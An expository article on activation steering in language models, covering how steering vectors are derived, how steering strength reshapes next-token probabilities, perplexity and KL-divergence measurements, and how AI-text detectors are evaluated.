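# How activation steering changes the measurable properties of language model text

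## What activation steering is and how its effects are measured

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each next word, while it generates text. It leaves the model's trained weights unchanged and doesn't require a different prompt. Usually, a program adds one fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at a chosen point. This makes the text more cheerful, for example, or more formal, or more focused on weddings. This family of techniques is also called activation engineering or representation engineering. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the appeal of steering is mostly practical because it usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training of the weights) and adds little computation.

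Steered text usually sounds different from unsteered text. Determining whether it is also easier or harder to identify as machine-written takes different measurements.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", which is likely to continue with "blue", "green" or "clear" but not "refrigerator". To generate text, a program picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again.

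The model computes the probabilities through a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 1,600 in GPT-2-XL. Each layer then has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. Each step computes an update and adds it to the vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream, and note that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. This is why something added halfway up the stack can still affect the output.

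After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one number per vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(z) = \frac{e^{y_z}}{\sum_{z'} e^{y_{z'}}}$$

where $y_z$ is the logit of token $z$. The probabilities must sum to 1, so raising one logit takes probability away from every other token.

### The steering rule

Steering inserts one extra addition into this process. In the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, it is

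$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one layer and one token position, $v$ is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. Setting α = 0 leaves $h$ unchanged, and a negative α shifts it in the opposite direction. The layers above apply the same computation to the shifted input, so the logits change.

Adding a fixed vector is usually justified by the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept such as politeness as a direction in its activation space. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) finds much stronger support for a weak version, in which some concepts are directions, than for the strong version, in which all of them are. It also discusses the possibility that models encode more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. The directions would then overlap, so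 steering along one would also affect others. This would complicate measurement, since a vector built for warmth might also change sentence length or how predictable the text is.

### Where the vector comes from

The name "steering vector" goes back to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, who found theirs by direct optimisation. They froze the weights of a small GPT-2, chose a target sentence $x$, and started from a random vector. Gradient descent then adjusted the vector to make the sentence as probable as possible:

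$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, v)$$

When they added the result in the middle of the 12-layer stack, the model reproduced its target sentence almost perfectly. This control is narrow because each sentence needs its own vector. To change sentiment, they averaged the vectors for 100 positive review sentences, did the same for 100 negative ones, and used the difference between the two averages, which turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty". Later versions optimise a single vector over many example responses. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, includes one of these.

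Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed a steering vector without optimisation. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. When they added this difference to the activations, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A single pair of prompts gives a noisy estimate, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (later papers often cite it under the name Rimsky), averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter that showed the behaviour and the other with the alternative letter, so most other differences cancelled out.

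The general form of this approach is the difference of means:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} h_j - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j$$

where $P$ is a set of texts with the desired property, $N$ is a set without it, and $h_j$ is the activation vector for text $j$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a model write 500 responses displaying a trait, and for $N$ used either 500 responses displaying its opposite or 500 texts generated from an empty prompt. They averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each text, then over each set, and subtracted. The choice of $N$ matters because the vector carries every average difference between the two sets. If the casual texts also happen to be shorter, some of that shortness ends up in $v$. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) also covers a close relative of the method, in which a linear classifier learns to tell the two sets of activations apart and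 its weights serve as the steering vector.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies candidate vectors without contrasting texts. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector $x$ from a small number of active parts:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each part is an SAE feature with a fixed decoder direction $d_i$ and an activity $f_i(x)$, which is zero for nearly all features on any given token. The term $b$ is a constant offset. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and the amount of activity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found fewer than 300 active on an average token. Many features match something a person can describe. For example, nearly all of one feature's strongest activations were on references to the Golden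 Gate Bridge.

One can steer with a feature by using $d_i$ directly as $v$, or by clamping the feature, which means holding its activity at a fixed value $c$ and leaving the rest of the activation vector unchanged. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses clamping, and its procedure reduces to $x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$. Clamping is therefore the same steering rule with a strength, $c - f_i(x)$, that varies from token to token.

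None of these methods is clearly better than prompting. Wu and colleagues found that prompting steered better than every method that edits activations, and that SAE features did worse than even the difference of means. Jørgensen and Hansen attribute part of the poor SAE result to badly chosen features. When they chose features with their own labelling procedure, SAE steering came close to a light form of fine-tuning but still did worse than prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on 15 metrics. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than the prompting baseline without also doing more damage, on average, to fluency, task performance and other properties it should not have changed. Methods that learn their intervention by training generally had a better trade-off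 than differences of means and SAE directions. These comparisons used Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Steering still has the advantage over prompting that one can adjust its strength, α, continuously.

### Layer, position and strength

Anyone using a steering vector has to decide where to add it and how strongly. Researchers commonly choose middle layers. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger. But Turner and colleagues' vector for weddings worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, so the best place seems to depend on the vector as well as the model.

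Researchers also add the steering vector at different token positions. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the user's prompt, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues added theirs at every position in the prompt.

Values of α are not comparable between papers because the size of the shift is α times the length of $v$, and some researchers rescale $v$ to length 1 while others leave its length unchanged. Panickssery and colleagues illustrate their method with multipliers of 2 and −2, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues use values up to 200. Within one setup, a larger α is not always better. Panickssery and colleagues capped their range because GPT-4 and human readers judged that larger multipliers degraded the text. The probability of an individual token can also rise and then fall as α grows.

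### Measuring the text

One basic measurement is how probable a text is under some model. The log-likelihood adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens. It falls with every extra token, so researchers usually average it per token and report perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

for a text of $L$ tokens. If a model gives every token in the text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Lower means more predictable.

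The probabilities come from a scoring model, which need not be the model that wrote the text. Turner and colleagues used a steered GPT-2-XL to score existing sentences from the web. Its perplexity fell on the sentences about weddings, which is evidence that steering had shifted the model. They also used a GPT-3 model to score text that a steered model had generated, as a check on fluency. The drop in perplexity in the wedding experiment doesn't show whether another model would assign low perplexity to the steered model's own writing.

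A simpler way to measure steering is to count features of the text. With the wedding vector applied at its best layer, over 90% of the completions in Turner and colleagues' experiment contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. To measure style, researchers can count contractions, adjectives, exclamation marks or the words in each sentence. Counts are exact and easy to compute, but they only cover features the researcher thought to list.

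For qualities that resist counting, researchers turn to a classifier or a reader. Subramani and colleagues used a classifier trained on restaurant and business reviews to check whether sentiment had flipped. More recent work mostly uses a model judge, a language model that rates or labels the text. The judge in Wu and colleagues' benchmark gives 0, 1 or 2 for how well the response incorporates the concept ($C$), how well it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

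$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

with $O = 0$ if any part is 0. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a response full of the concept but unreadable gets nothing. Human raters can answer the same questions, at greater cost, and they are the check on whether the model judge can be trusted.

An AI-text detector gives each text a score for how likely it is to be machine-written, whether it works from token probabilities or from a trained classifier. A score on its own means little. To find out how well a detector works, one needs a set of machine texts and a set of human texts, and a way of comparing the two sets of scores. The most common summary is AUROC, the probability that a random machine text $M$ gets a higher score $s$ than a random human text $H$:

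$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(M) > s(H)\big)$$

(ties count as half). A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

The other summary is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The evaluator chooses what share of human texts may be wrongly flagged, say 1%, sets the threshold that produces that rate, and reports the share of machine texts above the threshold. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) argues that AUROC alone is inadequate here because the worst harms come from accusing human writers, and it sets the false-positive rate at 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. It also reports that AUROC and the true-positive rate are often uncorrelated at false-positive rates below 1%.

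For example, suppose a detector scores 10% of human texts above every machine text and the other 90% below every machine text. Its AUROC is 0.9, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the threshold is above all the machine texts, so it detects none of them. Now suppose a second detector scores 40% of machine texts above every human text and does no better than chance at separating the rest from human texts. Its AUROC is only 0.7, but it detects about 40% of machine texts at the same false-positive rate.

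### Style and detectability

An invented example shows how these measurements can come apart. Someone asks a model why the library closed early. Without steering, it writes:

> The library closed early on Tuesday because the heating system had failed.

With a vector for casual speech added, it writes:

> Yeah, the library shut early Tuesday, the heating's gone again, hasn't it?

Both sentences have 12 words, so average sentence length doesn't change. The number of contractions rises from 0 to 2. A human reader or a model judge would rate the steered sentence as more casual and would probably rate both as fluent. Perplexity could rise or fall, depending on the scoring model and its context. A model trained mainly on edited prose would probably assign the steered sentence a higher perplexity, but one that had just processed a page of chatty dialogue might not.

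Whether steering makes text harder to detect depends on how the detector scores human texts as well as machine texts. Suppose a detector gives each of a thousand unsteered texts a score of 0.90 and each of their steered counterparts 0.70. If every human text scores below 0.60, the AUROC is 1 with or without steering. If instead a fifth of the human texts score 0.80 and the rest score below 0.60, the same drop in machine scores lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.8 and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives from 100% to zero.

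Perceived style is the tone or manner that human readers or model judges report in a text, for example that it "sounds human". A reader can report it for a single sentence. Detectability is how well a given detector separates a set of machine-written texts from a set of human-written ones, so a claim about it has to name the detector and the human texts, and preferably give an error rate. Steering could make a text sound far more human to readers but leave it just as detectable, or it could make a detector fail without changing the tone readers perceive.

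## How steering strength changes next-token probabilities

As the steering strength α increases, most words related to the target concept gain probability up to some value of α and then lose it to a few others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this for a simplified language model and looked for the same pattern in eleven real ones. They also worked out how α affects the total probability of a concept and the model's predictions of ordinary text, and what happens when α is very large.

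### The simplified model

In the simplified model, the vocabulary is divided into separate concepts of equal size. The paper's example has nine tokens: three lowercase letters, three uppercase letters and three Greek letters. The context, meaning the tokens so far, contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token can come from any concept. Token $z$ has probability $a_z$ of coming next if the context comes from the same concept, and a lower probability $b_z$ otherwise. These probabilities depend only on the context's concept, so "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG", but equally likely after any lowercase context.

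The network is also simple. It is an unconstrained features model, which has no attention layers. Training directly sets a vector $h_j$ for each context $c_j$, and multiplying that vector by a matrix $W$ gives the logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data.

Real contexts mix concepts, and a concept such as honesty doesn't correspond to a fixed list of words. But with these simplifications one can calculate the effect of steering exactly. Steering adds $\alpha v$ to $h_j$, where $v$ is the difference of means between a set of contexts $P$ with the target concept and an equally large set $N$ without it. Because $W$ is linear, each token's logit shifts by α times the difference between its average logit over $P$ and its average logit over $N$. In a perfectly trained model, a logit is the log of the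 token's probability plus a constant that the softmax ignores. The shift for token $z$ is therefore $\alpha M(z)$, where

$$M(z) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \log p(z \mid c_i) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} \log p(z \mid c_i)$$

The paper calls $M(z)$ the log-odds of the token. If "ecstatic" has a probability of 0.02 after every joyful context and 0.001 after every other context, its log-odds are ln 20, or about 3. A token that is equally likely after both kinds of context has log-odds of 0.

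Putting the shifted logits into the softmax gives

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

where $p(z)$ is the token's unsteered probability in the current context. In other words, steering multiplies each probability by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and then rescales them all to sum to 1.

Tokens from the target concept always have positive log-odds in this model. The log-odds of other tokens depend on $N$. Suppose the target is lowercase. If $N$ contains only uppercase contexts, uppercase letters get negative log-odds and Greek letters get 0. If half of the contexts in $N$ are Greek instead, both groups get negative log-odds, and the uppercase letters' log-odds are half as large as before.

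### Most tokens rise and then fall

In an invented example with three tokens, an unsteered model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "okay", 0.2 to "happy" and 0.1 to "ecstatic" after "I feel". Adding a steering vector for joy at strength α raises their logits by 0, α and 3α, respectively.

| α | "okay" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
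| 1 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "happy" rises a little and then falls sharply, even though its logit keeps rising. At first "happy" gains more probability from "okay" than it loses to "ecstatic", whose logit rises three times as fast. Later "okay" has little probability left to lose, so the losses to "ecstatic" outweigh the gains.

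The general rule comes from differentiating the formula for $p_\alpha(z)$:

$$\frac{d p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\big(M(z) - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[M]\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\alpha[M]$ is the average log-odds of all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its log-odds are above this average. The average rises with α (its derivative is the variance of $M$, which can't be negative), so it passes each token's log-odds only once, and the token's probability peaks at that point. In the example, the average starts at 0.5 and reaches 1 at α ≈ 0.42, which is where "happy" peaks.

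The exceptions are the tokens with the highest log-odds, whose probabilities keep rising, and those with the lowest, whose probabilities keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept have lower log-odds than tokens inside it, so they peak earlier. Some peak at a negative α, so stronger positive steering only makes them less likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that there is a useful middle range of α, in which the target tokens have become more likely relative to the others but a few of them do not yet hold most of the probability. The peaks also move with the context because the average depends on the unsteered probabilities, so a fixed α that is too weak for one sentence could be too strong for another.

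### The target concept and other concepts

The total probability of the target concept always increases with α, even though most of its tokens eventually become less likely. Let $P_\alpha(C)$ be the total probability of the tokens in concept $C$. Its ordinary log-odds, $\log \frac{P_\alpha(C)}{1 - P_\alpha(C)}$, change with α at a rate equal to the average of $M$ inside the concept minus the average outside it. This difference is always positive for the target concept, so its total probability follows an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in the middle.

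If "happy" and "ecstatic" both count as joy in the example, their combined probability is 0.04, 0.10, 0.30, 0.78 and 0.98 at α = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The slope of the log-odds rises from 1.67 at α = 0 to 2.93 at α = 2 as "ecstatic" displaces "happy", so the curve isn't exactly logistic.

A concept loses probability throughout if all its tokens have lower log-odds than every other token. If a concept contains neither the highest nor the lowest log-odds, its probability goes to zero at large α according to the paper's formula, in which the change in probability approaches minus the unsteered value. The proof supports the formula, since only the tokens with the highest log-odds keep any probability at large α. However, the paper's prose describes the concept's probability as returning to its unsteered value.

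Suppose that after an uppercase context the next token is uppercase with probability 0.8, Greek with 0.1 and lowercase with 0.1, and that after a lowercase context the probabilities of uppercase and lowercase are swapped. A vector from uppercase to lowercase gives the three groups log-odds of −ln 8, 0 and ln 8. Applying this vector to an uppercase context raises the probability of a Greek letter from 0.10 to 0.15 at α = 0.5, returns it to 0.10 at α = 1, and lowers it to 0.015 at α = 2. The probability approaches zero as α increases further.

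At α = 1 the steered probabilities in this example are exactly those of a lowercase context. At α = 2 the next token is lowercase 98% of the time, more often than after any context in the training data. So in this simple setting, steering past α = 1 exaggerates the target concept.

### Cross-entropy near α = 0

Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, so a higher value means worse predictions. For a small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that steering raises it by approximately

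$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j \,\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ in the training data and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of the log-odds under the unsteered probabilities for that context. The formula uses a variance because only differences between logit shifts matter. Adding the same number to every logit would change nothing.

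In the "I feel" example, the variance is 0.85, and the formula underestimates the rise by more as α grows. At α = 0.1 it gives a rise of 0.0043 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while the exact rise is 0.0045. At α = 0.5 it gives 0.106 against an exact 0.141, and at α = 2 it gives 1.70 against 2.75. So one can't extrapolate from the rise at a small α to the rise under a strong intervention.

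### Very strong steering

If α keeps growing in the simplified model, cross-entropy grows without limit and all the probability goes to the tokens with the highest log-odds. A real transformer behaves differently because it normalises each activation vector to a standard length before using it.

Suppose two prompts lead to activation vectors of (3, 4) and (−3, 4), and the steering vector is (1, 0). Without steering, rescaling the activation vectors to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). With α = 100, they become (103, 4) and (97, 4) before rescaling and both are approximately (1.00, 0.04) afterwards, so the difference between the prompts has almost disappeared.

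The layers above the intervention can't restore it. Each one normalises its input before computing an update, so its update stays within a fixed size while $\alpha v$ keeps growing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach

$$\mathrm{LN}(v)\,W^\top$$

where LN is the normalisation before the output matrix $W$. This expression doesn't contain the prompt. With very strong steering, the model has the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked, and its cross-entropy stops rising.

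With strong steering, the vector raises the probability of a small set of words. At α = 200, the ten most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "cardiovascular", "neurological" and "patients" for medicine. The words for lying, which included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", were less closely related to the concept.

### Tests on eleven models

The eleven models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion, and included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. The main experiments covered 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics, and usually steered a middle layer.

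Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for the rise and fall by plotting the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200. Most rose to a peak and then fell, while a few kept rising, as the theory predicts. Because these tokens were chosen for being probable under strong steering, the plot provides little evidence about the rest of the vocabulary. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest log-odds will become the most probable under strong steering. That was true when they steered the final layer. At intermediate layers, where researchers usually steer, the simplified model gets the shape of the curves right but doesn't reliably predict which tokens become most probable.

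The test of the predicted S-shaped curve used 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every value of α. A model judge, Gemma 3 12B, decided whether each completion expressed the concept. One related word was enough to count, even if the completion made no sense. Most curves were roughly S-shaped, but the paper describes the prediction as only "partially verified" across the full set of models, concepts and layers. Steering early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and lying was harder to steer toward than joy. In some cases the most probable token was a full stop or a dash, and the text degenerated.

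The model judge caused some of the mismatch. Steering a small Gemma 3 model towards evil produced a curve that rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Giving the judge examples of sad or gloomy text that should not count as evil removed most of this early rise.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say statements typical of, for example, a narcissist, and varied both the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt. In their mathematical model, steering shifts the log-odds of the persona in proportion to its strength, so the persona's probability follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases. The model's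 predictions for data left out of the fitting had a 0.98 correlation with the real probabilities. This is good support for the S shape, although the correlation also reflects the effect of the examples in the prompt.

The cross-entropy results were the clearest. On one million tokens of web text from the FineWeb dataset, every model's cross-entropy formed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 and levelled off when steering was strong in either direction.

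### When steering improves predictions

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from the cross-entropy result that "steering necessarily degrades global performance". "Global" here refers to an average over the whole training distribution. The theorem assumes that the unsteered model already predicts that distribution perfectly, so any change to its predictions makes them worse on average.

Steering can still make individual texts more likely. In the "I feel" example at α = 0.5, the log-probability of "ecstatic" rises by 1.11 nats and that of "happy" by 0.11, while that of "okay" falls by 0.39. The average log-probability falls by 0.141 nats because "okay" is the most common continuation, but the steered model better predicts the 30% of texts that continue with "ecstatic" or "happy". Turner and colleagues observed this in an experiment where steering towards weddings lowered perplexity on sentences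 about weddings.

If the model is imperfectly trained, steering can lower even its average cross-entropy, because the formula then gains a term proportional to α that can be negative. Suppose the model still predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but people continue with "okay" 60% of the time, "happy" 20% and "ecstatic" 20%. The model gives "ecstatic" too little probability, and steering toward joy with α = 0.25 lowers cross-entropy by 0.044 nats. The FineWeb tests suggest that this effect is small on general web text, where real models are close to optimal. It could be larger on narrower types of text that a model predicts badly.

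The discussion above covers a steered model's predictions of existing text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) instead uses an unsteered model to score the text that a steered model writes.

Performance can also mean success at a task. Steering towards evil lowered a model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and the loss grew with α. But in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) steered reasoning models towards shorter written reasoning without losing accuracy. They built the vector from 50 pairs of long and concise solutions to mathematics problems. On the MATH500 benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 3,984 to 1,543 tokens, while its accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. Much of the unsteered reasoning consisted of repeated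 checks, so shortening it did little harm to the answers, although stronger steering did lower accuracy.

### Limiting the change with KL divergence

One way to keep steering from going too far is to limit how much it changes the next-token probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z P(z) \log \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. In the "I feel" example at α = 0.5, KL(unsteered ‖ steered) is 0.141 nats, the same as the rise in cross-entropy, and KL(steered ‖ unsteered) is 0.176 nats.

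Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use an approximation that is easy to compute. Their method adds a separate vector $u$ at each position, just before the output matrix $W$. For small $u$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{steered} \,\|\, \text{unsteered}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} u^\top F u = \tfrac{1}{2} \mathrm{Var}_{z \sim p}\big[(Wu)_z\big]$$

Here $(Wu)_z$ is the amount that $u$ adds to the logit of token $z$, and $F = W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to a shift in each direction. If the logit shifts are $\alpha M(z)$, the right-hand side is $\frac{1}{2}\alpha^2 \mathrm{Var}(M)$, the same expression as in the cross-entropy theorem for a single context. The estimate of 0.106 nats therefore applies to both directions of the KL divergence, which differ only when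 $\alpha$ is large enough for higher-order terms to matter.

Two steering vectors of the same length can have very different effects on the output, and the approximation reflects this. When steering raises one token's logit by 1, the approximate KL divergence between the original and steered distributions is 0.125 nats if the token's original probability was 0.5, but only 0.0005 nats if it was 0.001.

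The method searches for vectors that make responses score higher with a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. It generates a batch of responses, scores them, and adjusts each $u$ to increase the reward. At every step it also subtracts a multiple of $Fu$ from $u$, with $F$ averaged over responses from the unsteered model. This shrinks $u$ most in the directions that change the probabilities most, which discourages large changes without ruling them out.

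Entesari and colleagues compared several versions on 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The table shows the KL divergence summed over all tokens of a response. AISP is an earlier method that searches by random sampling.

| Method | Length of steering vectors | KL (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty | 339.9 | 47.5 | 9.60 |
| No penalty | 474.6 | 162.2 | 9.31 |
| AISP | 2,631.7 | 303.9 | 9.28 |
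| Direct KL penalty | 459.3 | 120.1 | 8.49 |
| Penalty on vector length | 48.3 | 0.92 | 8.39 |

Compared with no penalty, the Fisher penalty shortened the vectors by 28% and cut the KL divergence by 71%. In the approximation above, KL divergence grows with the square of the vector's length, so the shortening alone would cut it by about 49%. The rest probably came from better directions. Penalising length alone almost eliminated the change in output, but the reward was then lower than the 8.89 from picking the best of 256 unsteered responses. The reward differences are less certain than the KL differences, because rewards varied by about 3 points between prompts and the same reward model guided the search and scored the results. The KL figures come from text that the unsteered model wrote, but a steered model soon writes different text, where the divergence might be larger.

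With a fixed steering vector, one can use a KL budget to choose the strength. Azizi and colleagues allow a divergence of 0.001 nats. If the logits change in proportion to α, their bound gives

$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{a}$$

where ε is the budget and $a$ is the length of the vector of logit shifts at α = 1. Their full formula reduces this value further when the logits respond in a curved way. In the "I feel" example $a$ is $\sqrt{10}$, so the maximum α is 0.02 and the true divergence is about 0.00017 nats, a sixth of the budget. The bound is cautious here because it allows for the worst possible set of token probabilities. In practice, though, they estimate $a$ as the median over 50 activation vectors, so the budget isn't guaranteed in contexts that are more sensitive than the median. In a test on MATH500, the strength they chose was close to the point where accuracy began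 to drop.

*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses a simpler procedure that adapts to each context. It tries a set of strengths and selects the largest one that keeps the next-token probabilities within a KL divergence threshold of the unsteered ones.

Another option is to change the path the activation follows as steering strength increases. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, steered Gemma 3 4B from base verbs to third-person verbs after a phrase ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". When they added the vector in the usual way, probability leaked to unrelated tokens such as "to" at intermediate strengths, much as it did to the Greek letters above. Their alternative, dual steering, adds the vector to the probability-weighted average of all tokens' output vectors, then finds the activation that would produce the new average. They prove that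 this reaches a given level of the concept with the smallest possible KL(unsteered ‖ steered). With dual steering, probability in the example moved directly from "maintain" to "maintains".

Limiting the divergence at each token still allows a larger divergence over a whole text, because the per-token divergences add up. At 0.001 nats per token, a 1,000-token response can accumulate 1 nat. A long steered text can therefore be easier to distinguish from unsteered text than a short one, even when the change at each token is too small to notice.

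## Likelihood and repetition in steered text

Papers on activation steering use the word "perplexity" for three different measurements. One can rise while another falls, even for the same model at the same steering strength. A perplexity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which text was scored and which model scored it.

### Three measurements called perplexity

For fixed-text perplexity, the steered model scores text that already exists, such as Wikipedia articles. This shows how well it still predicts ordinary writing.

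For self-perplexity, the steered model scores its own output with the steering still switched on. This shows how concentrated its probabilities have become.

Output perplexity measures how improbable the steered model's text is under a model without steering. The scoring model can be the same model with the vector removed or a different model.

In the "I feel" example, steering at α = 2 lowers the probability of "okay" from 0.7 to 0.016 and of "happy" from 0.2 to 0.035, and raises that of "ecstatic" from 0.1 to 0.949.

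| Measurement | Text | Scoring model | α = 0 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-text perplexity | unsteered | steered | 2.23 | 34.9 |
| Self-perplexity | steered | steered | 2.23 | 1.26 |
| Output perplexity | steered | unsteered | 2.23 | 9.45 |

The steered model nearly always writes "ecstatic" and gives that word a high probability, so its self-perplexity is close to 1. The unsteered model gives "ecstatic" a probability of 0.1, so the same text has a higher perplexity under that model. Fixed-text perplexity rises most because 70% of ordinary continuations are "okay", and the steered model gives that word a probability close to zero.

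Output perplexity combines two effects. If $q$ is the steered distribution and $p$ the unsteered one, its logarithm is

$$-\sum_z q(z)\log p(z) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the steered distribution, which is also the logarithm of self-perplexity. In the example this is 0.234 + 2.012 = 2.246 nats. Steering usually increases the KL divergence, but it can also reduce the entropy, and sometimes the reduction is larger. At α = −1, which steers away from joy, the model writes "okay" 90% of the time instead of 70%, and output perplexity falls from 2.23 to 1.63. The text has become more commonplace, which isn't the same as better. Likelihood-based detectors are sensitive to this difference because they work from the same kind of score.

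These figures assume the program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the unsteered model would write "okay" every time and the model at α = 2 would write "ecstatic" every time. Output perplexity would then rise from 1.43 to 10. The decoding method therefore affects both the baseline and the steered result.

### Steered models scoring fixed text

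Turner and colleagues used this measurement in their wedding experiment. In the same work, a vector computed from the word "worst" lowered GPT-2's perplexity on negative Yelp reviews and raised it on positive ones, as Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) describe in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*.

Hao and colleagues ran a similar test with an SAE feature for French in Gemma 2 2B. They steered with the feature and looked for the largest changes in likelihood among random texts from the Pile, a large collection used to train language models. Likelihood rose most for a French discussion of how to spell "pas de souci" and fell most for a Dutch article about a footballer.

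Their main perplexity experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct and steering vectors for personality traits, political bias, honesty, power-seeking and similar targets. They collected the unsteered model's answers to a set of questions, then measured the steered model's perplexity on those answers. At a steering strength of 1, perplexity got worse for almost all topics. A second set of free-form questions also showed no detectable improvements. They conclude that steering vectors generally harm performance.

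That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. When the text is a random sample from the unsteered model, steering must raise its average cross-entropy, as in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theorem. This increase isn't guaranteed for greedy answers, but they consist of the tokens that are most probable under the unsteered model, so that model still has a large advantage. Hao and colleagues describe the measurement as an approximation to the KL divergence between the two models. It shows that the vectors changed the model's answers, but not whether the new answers were worse.

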